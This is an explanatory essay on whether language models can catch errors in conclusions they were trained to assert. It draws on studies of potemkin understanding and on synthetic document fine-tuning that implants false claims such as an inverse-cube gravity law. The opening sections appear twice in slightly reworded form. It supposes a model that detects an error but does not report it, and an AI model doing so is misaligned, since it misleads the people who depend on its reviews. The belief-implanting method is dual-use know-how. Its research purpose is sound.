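# Whether language models can detect errors in conclusions they were trained to reproduce

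## Repeating a conclusion, applying it and checking it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token given the text so far. Developers train these models to state many conclusions, from the boiling point of water to the judgement that a certain request should be refused. An *endorsed conclusion* is a claim that training has made a model likely to assert, whether or not the claim is true. *Error detection* means judging that a claim or argument is wrong and saying where or why. A model could in principle endorse a conclusion without being able to detect errors in it or in the arguments for it, as a pupil can recite a theorem but accept a faulty proof of it. This matters because people now ask language models to review code, proofs, medical advice and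 the output of other models.

### What training rewards

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. When a textbook prints a formula, training lowers the loss by raising the probability of those symbols in that place, even if the formula is mistakenly inverted, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Some pretraining text does consist of checking, such as errata, referee reports, marked homework and forum threads in which somebody finds a mistake. Learning to predict this text gives the model practice at imitating error detection as well as at reciting conclusions.

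*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes the harsher view that a language model reproduces a probable explanation rather than reasoning towards the best one, though it stays agnostic about future systems. The training objective alone cannot settle whether this is true, because it determines what training rewards but not what computation the network uses to produce the rewarded output.

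Fine-tuning on examples applies the same loss to a smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer the developers want. The model becomes likely to give that answer to similar prompts. No example rewards the model for rejecting a slightly wrong version of the answer unless the developers also include such versions with the errors pointed out.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the grader is a person, or a second model that imitates people's preferences, the reward reflects what people approve of, including their mistakes. If the grader is a program that compares the last line with an answer key, the reward is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel therefore gets the same reward as one with no errors. Gao, Xu and colleagues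 (2025) argue in *CORE* that this signal is too coarse to specify which concept a solution should use or where in the argument it belongs. An outcome reward may still encourage checking indirectly, since a model that catches its own errors will reach the right answer more often.

### A pendulum and its misprint

The period of a simple pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. A 1 m pendulum therefore has a period of about 2.0 s. A model can *repeat* this result if it completes "the period of a pendulum is" with the right symbols, and can *apply* it if it works out that the same pendulum would have a period of about 4.9 s on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s².

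Suppose a page misprints the period of a pendulum as 2π√(g/L) instead of 2π√(L/g). For L = 1 m, the misprint gives about 19.7 per second, which is a frequency. A period should be in seconds, and the correct formula gives seconds because metres divided by metres per second squared leaves seconds squared, whose square root is seconds. Anyone who understands dimensions can therefore reject the misprint without knowing the right formula. Someone who has only played on a swing can reject it too, because it implies that a longer pendulum swings faster. *Checking*, in this sense, draws on knowledge that need not include the conclusion itself.

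Other corruptions are harder to detect. The formula π√(L/g) has the right units and gives a plausible period of 1.0 s for a one-metre pendulum, so rejecting it requires deriving the correct formula, remembering it or timing a pendulum. The correct formula, 2π√(L/g), holds only for small swings (for a pendulum released at 90° to the vertical, the true period is about 18% longer), so a page that omits this condition also contains an error, one that readers can't detect from the printed symbols alone.

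A model can repeat a conclusion correctly and still fail to apply it. Gao and colleagues took exercises that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, had failed for conceptual reasons and asked it to describe the concept involved, which it did correctly in most cases. Their example resembles the pendulum misprint. GPT-4o restated the Rational Root Theorem, which relates the numerator and denominator of a fractional root to different coefficients of the polynomial, but misjudged a problem in which the two were swapped. Because GPT-4o had already failed all of these exercises, the results show that the gap exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

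In the same study, three smaller models took multiple-choice quizzes with the options in their original order and in three shuffled orders. A question counted as solved only if the model got all four versions right. Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74% to 46%. Part of that fall comes from the stricter rule, since four independent answers, each with a 74% chance of being right, would all be right only about 30% of the time. Even so, a model that understood the concept well should have scored almost as high as before.

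A model can also appear to check a formula when it is only comparing strings. It might reject 2π√(g/L) because it differs from the familiar formula, without checking the units. One way to test for this is to show the model T = 2π/√(g/L), which looks like the misprint but is correct.

### Hits and false alarms

Testing whether a model can detect errors requires two measures. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong items that the model flags as wrong, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it flags as wrong. If a model reads 50 faulty derivations and 50 sound ones, and flags 40 of the faulty and 10 of the sound, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. A model that flags everything scores 100% on both, so a high hit rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell wrong items from correct ones.

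Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of correction in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They took answer keys that listed every acceptable answer to a question, planted mistakes by adding a wrong entry or deleting a right one, and had language models review the result. After subtracting the rate at which the models reported errors in clean keys, detection was 0.30 for added entries and 0.09 for deleted ones, and the interval around the second figure (−0.01 to 0.20) includes zero. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry that is on the page but has to come up with a missing one to notice it, as with the small-swing condition.

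### Potemkin understanding

The best-known attempt to measure the gap between stating a concept and using it is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025). They ask why passing an exam shows that a person understands a subject, when the exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Their answer is that people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

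The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string as a valid or invalid use of the concept. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The name alludes to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. A human exam is therefore a valid test of a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as ours. This condition is stronger than necessary, since an exam would also work if its questions caught the model's nonhuman misunderstandings, but nobody designs human exams to do that.

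*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) raises a similar concern based on published scores, which often drop when a new benchmark appears. The new test may be harder, or prior exposure to the old one may have inflated the earlier scores.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept, produce an instance under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for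 editing. Because random guessing would get half of the classification questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that 1 corresponds to chance, which means the models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples.

In one of their cases, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to apply it when writing its own lines. When asked, it recognised the error, saying that the lines did not rhyme.

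The authors tested this more widely by having nine models produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what they had written. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o (these are again half the published scores, which were doubled). In another automated test, models wrote new questions on a concept, answered them both correctly and with a deliberate slight error, and graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The authors regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the count misses cases where the grader wrongly approves a bad answer.

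A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the premise that a correct definition shows understanding. It argues that even students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding, and that the study has no human baseline to show how large this gap is in people. The post also alleges that the authors inflated their numbers by doubling them, and it prints a table with every rate halved. This overcorrects, because the authors doubled only the classification column of their main results. The 40% error rates for generating and editing should not have been halved. The post nonetheless grants that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, and doubts that people would do as badly.

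The missing baseline seems to me the more serious complaint.

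## Repeating a conclusion, applying it and checking it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the preceding text, and writes by using those probabilities to choose one token at a time. Developers train these models to state many conclusions, from the boiling point of water to the judgement that a certain request should be refused. An *endorsed conclusion* is a claim that training has made a model likely to assert, whether or not the claim is true. *Error detection* means judging that a claim or argument is wrong and saying where or why. A model could in principle assert an endorsed conclusion without being able to detect errors in it or in arguments for it, just as a pupil can recite a theorem but accept a faulty proof of it. This matters because people now ask language models to review code, proofs,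 medical advice and the output of other models.

### What training rewards

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a textbook prints a formula correctly, training lowers the loss by raising the probability of those symbols in that context. If the textbook prints the formula upside down, training raises the probability of the inverted version in the same way, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Some pretraining text does identify errors, such as errata, referee reports, marked homework and forum threads in which somebody finds a mistake. Learning to predict this text well gives the model practice at imitating error detection, so pretraining teaches more than how to repeat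 conclusions.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a language model reproduces a probable explanation rather than reasoning towards the best one, though it takes no position on future systems. The training objective alone can't show whether this is right, because it determines what training rewards but not what computation the network uses to produce its answers.

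Fine-tuning on examples applies the same loss to a smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer the developers want. The model becomes likely to give that answer to similar prompts. Unless the developers also include slightly wrong answers and point out the errors, no example trains the model to reject a wrong variant.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the grader is a person, or a second model that imitates people's preferences, the reward reflects what people approve of, even when they are mistaken. If the grader is a program that compares the last line with an answer key, the reward is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORE*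 that this signal is too coarse to specify which concept a solution should use or where in the argument it belongs. It may still encourage checking indirectly, since a model that catches its own mistakes will reach the right answer more often.

### A pendulum and its misprint

The period of a simple pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. For L = 1 m this gives about 2.0 s. A model can *repeat* this result if it completes "the period of a pendulum is" with the right formula, and can *apply* it if it works out that the same pendulum has a period of about 4.9 s on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s².

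Suppose a page misprints the period of a pendulum as 2π√(g/L) instead of 2π√(L/g). For L = 1 m, the misprint gives about 19.7, and the units are wrong as well. Dividing metres per second squared by metres and taking the square root gives "per second", a unit of frequency, whereas a period should be in seconds. Anyone who understands dimensions can therefore reject the misprint without knowing the right formula. Someone who has only watched things swing can also reject it, because it implies that a longer pendulum swings faster. *Checking*, in this sense, can draw on knowledge that doesn't include the conclusion itself.

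Other corruptions are harder to detect. The formula π√(L/g) for a pendulum's period has the right units and gives a plausible 1.0 s for a one-metre pendulum, so rejecting it requires deriving the correct formula, remembering it or timing a real pendulum. Errors of omission are also hard to detect, because they don't appear in any printed symbol. For example, the correct pendulum formula holds only for small swings, and a page that omits this condition is wrong about large ones (for a swing that starts at 90° to the vertical, the true period is about 18% longer).

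A model can repeat a conclusion correctly and still fail to apply it. Gao and colleagues took exercises that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, had failed for conceptual reasons, and asked it to describe the concept involved. It did so correctly in most cases. Their example resembles the pendulum misprint. GPT-4o restated the Rational Root Theorem, which ties the numerator and the denominator of a fractional root to different coefficients of the polynomial, yet misjudged a problem in which the two were swapped. Because GPT-4o had already failed these exercises, the result shows that the gap exists but provides little evidence of how common it is.

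In the same study, three smaller models took multiple-choice quizzes with the options in their original order and in three shuffled orders. A question counted as solved only if the model answered all four versions correctly. Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74% to 46% under this rule. Part of that drop comes from the rule's strictness, since four independent attempts at 74% each would all succeed only about 30% of the time. But a model that understood the concept well should have lost almost nothing.

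A model can also appear to check a formula when it is only comparing strings. It might reject 2π√(g/L) because it doesn't match the familiar formula, without checking the units. One way to test for this is to show the model T = 2π/√(g/L), which looks like the misprint but is correct.

### Hits and false alarms

A tester who wants to catch this sort of string-matching has to measure both the *hit rate*, which is the share of wrong items that a model flags as wrong, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct items that it flags as wrong. If a model reads 50 faulty derivations and 50 sound ones, and objects to 40 of the faulty and 10 of the sound, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. A model that objects to everything scores 100% on both, so a high hit rate alone doesn't show that a model can detect errors.

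Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of correction in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They took answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, added a wrong entry or deleted a right one, and had language models review the result. After subtracting the rate at which the models reported errors in clean keys, detection was 0.30 for added entries and 0.09 for deleted ones, and the interval around the second figure (−0.01 to 0.20) includes zero. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page but has to come up with a missing one, as with the small-swing condition.

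### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study the gap between stating a concept and using it. They start by asking why passing an exam shows that a person understands a subject, when the exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about it. They answer that people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

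The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string as a valid or an invalid use of the concept. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation agreeing with *f*\* on all of them agrees with *f*\* everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* somewhere else. A human exam is therefore a valid test of a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as ours. An exam would also work for a model with misunderstandings unlike ours if its questions happened to catch them, but examiners do not write questions for that purpose.

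*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) raises a similar concern based on published scores, which often drop when a new benchmark appears. The new test may be harder, or prior exposure to the old one may have inflated the earlier results.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured potemkins by testing whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept, produce an instance under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.40 for both generating and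 editing. For classifying, random guessing would get half the questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to chance. The average classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

In one of their cases, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to apply it, writing lines that did not fit. When asked directly, it recognised that its own lines did not rhyme.

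In a broader test of self-checking, nine models each produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified what they had written. They contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o (these figures are again half the published scores). In a further automated test, models wrote new questions on a concept, answered them, wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose, and graded all the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The paper treats this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the count misses cases where the grader wrongly approves a bad answer.

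*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise that a correct definition shows understanding in people. It argues that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding the material, and notes that the study has no human baseline to show how often people can define a concept but fail to apply it. The post also suggests that the researchers doubled error rates to make the numbers bigger, and it reprints the main table with every rate halved. But the researchers had doubled only the classification rates in that table, so the 40% error rates for generating and editing should not have been halved. The post still accepts the results as some evidence of poor generalisation, and says people probably would not do as badly.

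The more serious complaint is the lack of a human baseline. The evidence on whether people would fail the same tasks consists of examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, which are suggestive but don't measure how often people fail. The response to the other complaint, that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, was a simulation that also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. This stricter test improved the models' record on ten further questions only modestly. But the simulation required all ten answers to be right, and a model that classifies 93% of examples correctly would manage that less than half the time.

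A potemkin rate is also hard to use as a measure of error detection because it combines two mistakes, accepting a false instance and rejecting a true one. A reader cannot work out separate hit and false alarm rates from it.

### What newer models have changed

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Since then developers have put much of their effort into *reasoning models*, language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This has nearly closed the gap between explaining a short mechanical procedure and carrying it out. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models, including Claude Sonnet 4, that explained how to compare two decimals digit by digit but did not do it reliably. Letter counting is a similarly short task, and in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) six models' accuracy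 at it rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way.

Results are less consistent where there is no short procedure to follow. Chen and colleagues found that models judge single candidates better than they list all the acceptable ones. When a short rule such as "contains a double letter" defined the list, reasoning cut this gap for GPT-5.1 from 0.26 to 0.01 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious entries. When models had to write a test suite for a piece of code, reasoning cut the gap for Claude Opus from 0.27 to 0.10 but had no effect on the gap for GPT-5.1. Performance also varies across simple concepts. On the grid puzzles of *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 80% where the concept was "centre" and 44% where it was "same or different". In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where models must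 work out the hidden law of a simulated world, GPT-5.5 passed 64% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 45%.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) came closest to repeating the potemkin study. They had ten models, up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce outputs and then judge them. Agreement between outputs and judgments averaged 0.89 when the models had written a valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they had listed several, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models therefore still contradict themselves, but the tests differ too much from the earlier ones to compare the results directly.

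They also found that, across models, higher agreement went with more repetition of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after allowing for medical knowledge. The evidence is observational and comes from comparing ten models; within a single model, the association disappears. It also weakens substantially when the authors drop one test, in which the model gives a right answer on incomplete reasoning and then has the chance to endorse it. This suggests that some models simply tend to say yes, an explanation the authors acknowledge they have not ruled out. A model that approves everything it has written would show high agreement while detecting none of its errors.

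### Three failures that look alike

Suppose that a model reads the misprinted pendulum formula and lets it pass. The transcript alone does not reveal why, and at least three explanations fit. (Verbs like "see" and "hold" are shorthand here for patterns in a model's outputs and internal states.)

The model may be unable to detect the error. If so, it will flag the incorrect formula, 2π√(g/L), no more often than the correct one, 2π√(L/g), however the question is worded. A hint, such as a request to work out the units, may improve its performance, but it would be unclear whether the model already had the knowledge or got it from the hint. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but applied that information correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a related test, examples in the prompt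 raised its score from 40.9% to 61.5%. The paper does not infer from recovery under further training that the model had the knowledge all along, since the training may have supplied it.

A different model may detect the error but not report it. Reinforcement learning could produce this behavior if graders rewarded it, as could a prompt in which the user proudly presents the formula as his own. Such a model accepts the misprint in one setting and flags it in another, without any new information about pendulums.

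The model may instead have come to believe the false claim. It then computes 19.7 for the one-metre pendulum, builds further results on that number and, given the correct formula, may mark it as wrong. Its false-alarm rate on this topic can exceed its hit rate, which neither blindness nor silence would readily explain. Researchers can create such a false belief deliberately by training a model on documents that assert it.

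A model's behaviour in several settings can partly separate these cases. Its *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, provide another kind of evidence. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To build a probe for a concept, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) runs texts with and without the concept through a model and trains the classifier on the activations. A probe for truth is trained on true and false statements instead. If this probe classifies the misprint as false while the model's written answer accepts it, it is more likely that the model detected the error but didn't report it than that it failed to detect it.

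But the misprint is also a much rarer string than the real formula, so a probe that separates the two may only be detecting how rare the string is. Even if a probe does detect falsity, this shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it when it answers.

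## Models trained on documents that assert a falsehood

A model that believes a false claim should use it in later work, defend it when somebody objects, and tend to miss it in other people's writing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created such models through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true. They then measured *belief depth*, which is how far the implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge when the model uses it, when someone challenges it, and in the model's activations. This kind of fine-tuning suits the study of error detection because researchers know which false conclusion they taught the model and can compare the model before and after training.

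### How the training works

The researchers begin with a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true. One such claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context describes a discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the effect and a hedge fund that profits from it. This detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a single sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity weakens with the cube of distance, someone has to decide whether a year is still the same length.

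A language model then writes documents set in that world. It lists types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and generates ideas for specific documents of each type. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. The corpus for one claim contains 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model.

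Next the researchers put a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts. They then train the model as in pretraining, except that the marker's tokens don't count towards the loss. The marker and the web texts make the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated contexts. Without them, a model that has learned a false history of a drug for motor neurone disease may mention the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy.

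The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as a chat assistant. The researchers implanted one claim at a time by training a small set of weights added to the original ones, a technique called LoRA.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, instead of on varied documents, gave the false answer to direct questions about as often, but it applied the claim much less in tasks that only touched on the subject. The gap between repeating a conclusion and applying it therefore depends partly on how many different settings the conclusion appeared in during training. The documents' apparent authority made no clear difference, whether they quoted famous institutions, invented ones or none.

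### Four classes of falsehood, and two rival methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims and sorted them into four classes by how much of the original model's knowledge contradicted them. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which a model's pretraining text ends.

| Class | Example | What the original model has against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing, since the event is too recent |
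| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

The sorting was a matter of judgement, but a measurement broadly supports it. The researchers gave the original Llama multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability predicted how well the claim later took hold, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests (r² near 0.6).

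They compared document training with two other ways of changing what a model asserts. One is *prompting*, which leaves the weights unchanged and uses a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to present the claim as fact. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

*Mechanistic editing* directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it, so that the model associates "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which handles short, single-sentence facts, so they had to split each universe context into separate statements. Many of these did not fit the format well. For instance, a statement that an amendment passed by 52% to 48% means nothing without the amendment's name, but adding that context makes the edit less precise.

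### Applying the claim

Three tests measured whether a model used the implanted claim without being asked about it. In the *downstream tasks*, the model did work to which the claim was relevant. If the claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, the task might be to write code for a smart oven. *Causal implications* were questions about a consequence of the claim, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. *Fermi estimates* were rough, multi-step calculations of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better.

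Both document training and prompting led models to apply the false claims at high rates, though the rates were lower for egregious claims in the downstream tasks. Mechanistic editing largely failed. The paper plots most of its rates as bars without printed values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. The document-trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the synthetic documents were all in English.

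Some of these tasks contained strong cues. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim built the fictitious effect into the code and cited the fictitious research. But the request included a remark that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is nearly the claim itself. The mechanistically edited model did not use the fictitious effect, but it also put Fibonacci levels into its plan, probably because some real traders use them.

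A model prompted to assert a claim does about as well on these tests as one trained on it, so the tests can't show whether a model has adopted the claim or is following an instruction.

### Challenging the claim

The methods differed more clearly in the robustness tests. One implanted claim concerned an August 2022 referendum in which about 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the false version, the amendment passed 52% to 48%.

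The baseline test used open questions, such as whether the amendment passed or failed, and put no pressure on the model. The second test used an adversarial system prompt, which said that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Belief in the falsehood fell only slightly in the document-trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. On the Kansas question, the trained model replied that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information", while the prompted model corrected itself and said the amendment had failed.

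The warning does not identify the false claim, so to act on it, a model would have to work out which of its conclusions came from the recent training. Slocum and colleagues tested this ability separately. Models trained with the marker and the web texts could almost never name the implanted subject in a single reply. Models trained without them sometimes could, but about equally often whether the researchers described the recent information as true or as false. This suggests that training had made the subject prominent in those models but had not led them to treat it as suspect.

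In the *critique* test, the model first saw an answer that supported the false claim. The researchers then told it that a model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was false and what the right answer was. Document-trained models usually failed to find the falsehood, except for the least plausible claims. The Kansas model objected to a detail about a six-week abortion ban, contradicted its own objection, and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error at once. Models sometimes did better when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves.

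Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring error detection, but its results do not show how often models found the error. The judge scored the model's final answer, so a model could improve its score by changing that answer without locating the error. The request also implied that the text contained a mistake, which encourages a model to object to something, as the Kansas model did. Because the texts did contain a falsehood, the results also do not show how often models would report errors in accurate texts.

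The last test was a *debate*, in which Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false. The prompted models often conceded. The document-trained models mostly kept to the claim, and often tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from the universe context. In a related experiment, the researchers confronted the models with real-world facts that conflicted with the claim. The models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding, and continued to assert both the claim and the facts.

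A document in the prompt had more effect than an argument. When a simulated web search returned the true universe context, belief in the false claim dropped substantially. But when the same search returned the false context to the original Llama, it adopted the falsehood to a similar degree for most classes of claim. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the trained models were checking the claim, since they may have deferred to whatever the search returned.

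### The model that used an inverse-cube law

Much of this did not hold for egregious claims. One model was trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square as in Newton's law, so that doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. The model used this false law when it solved physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it.

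A model can check this claim in many ways. For example, if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the period of a circular orbit would grow with the square of the planet's distance from the Sun. Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, would then take about 27 years to complete an orbit instead of 12. The result doesn't show whether the model did a calculation like this or just recalled the familiar inverse-square law, but after training it clearly still had the knowledge needed to reject the falsehood.

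The two requests may resemble different parts of the training text. Physics problems look like the synthetic textbooks, whereas requests for a critique look more like the pretraining texts in which people correct each other's mistakes. Alternatively, telling the model that something was false, as the critique request did, may have been enough to make it look for the least probable claim on the page.

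The *context comparison* suggests that models can tell egregious falsehoods from the truth, rather than just objecting whenever asked to. In this test, a model reads the full false account and the full true account and chooses between them, so a tendency to object to everything gives it no advantage. Document-trained models did not choose the false account at high rates when the claim was egregious, but they chose it more often when the claim was more plausible.

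So a model can rely on an endorsed conclusion by default and still be able to reject it. Someone who only watched the gravity model solve physics problems would wrongly conclude that it couldn't detect the error.

### Longer thinking

More thinking might help a model reject a false claim if it has the ability to do so but isn't using it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on six implanted claims. Two were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the cutoff.

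They lengthened the model's thinking in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought; they asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles; they told the model to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day; and they forced an exact number of thinking tokens by cutting off long chains and preventing short ones from ending. Each time, they also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts.

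None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims. Slocum and colleagues stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that point. In one transcript of nearly 1,000 thinking tokens, which also appears in their summary of the work, the model trained on the false cake claim mentioned that 350°F is common advice but again settled on 450°F.

The model changed its answer within a chain of thought in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved from the false answer to the true one on egregious claims, and from the true answer to the false one on more plausible claims.

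The paper suggests that current training for reasoning gives models no incentive to question their deeply held beliefs, and that future training may not either, because the skill has little use in most tasks. This is plausible. Rewarding correct final answers in mathematics or code gives a model practice at finding slips in its own working, but probably little practice at doubting facts it already believed, since those are nearly always right. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Doing so would require a comparison with a model that was rewarded during training for questioning such facts.

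Thinking might also fail to help for a simpler reason, which is that a question about oven temperature gives the model nothing to work through. Reasoning raised accuracy at letter counting because a model can find the answer by going through the letters one at a time. For oven temperature, it can only rely on its memory, which the training has altered. Also, 1,200 tokens is short compared with later reasoning models, which often think for many times as long.

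Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size across several families of models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Belief was especially strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on synthetic chats because OpenAI offered no way to train it on documents. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers had developed their training method on Llama 3.3 70B, which adopted the claims most readily, and some other families scored about 20% lower on the harder tests.

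### Documents that carry a warning

To test whether models absorb falsehoods because they fail to notice that the documents are unreliable, the researchers added a notice to the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that these documents were false, but training on them still made the models believe the claims. The notices reduced belief only when the claims were egregious.

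Being able to detect a falsehood in a text therefore doesn't stop a model from learning the falsehood from it. The training loss doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. A model could learn that such claims follow such notices without changing its other answers, but in these experiments that mostly didn't happen.

One variation did prevent the model from adopting the claims. The researchers trained a model on chats in which the system prompt stated the claim, labelled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for the tests, the model no longer asserted the claim. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role without affecting its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents than in chats.

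### Belief or pretence

The document-trained models may also have been pretending. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original Llama to pretend that each false claim was true. The pretending model scored well on open questions and multiple choice, so those tests can't distinguish pretence from belief. But its score dropped when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, and dropped again in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. In those scenarios, the document-trained models held to subtle false claims and false claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the pretending model did.

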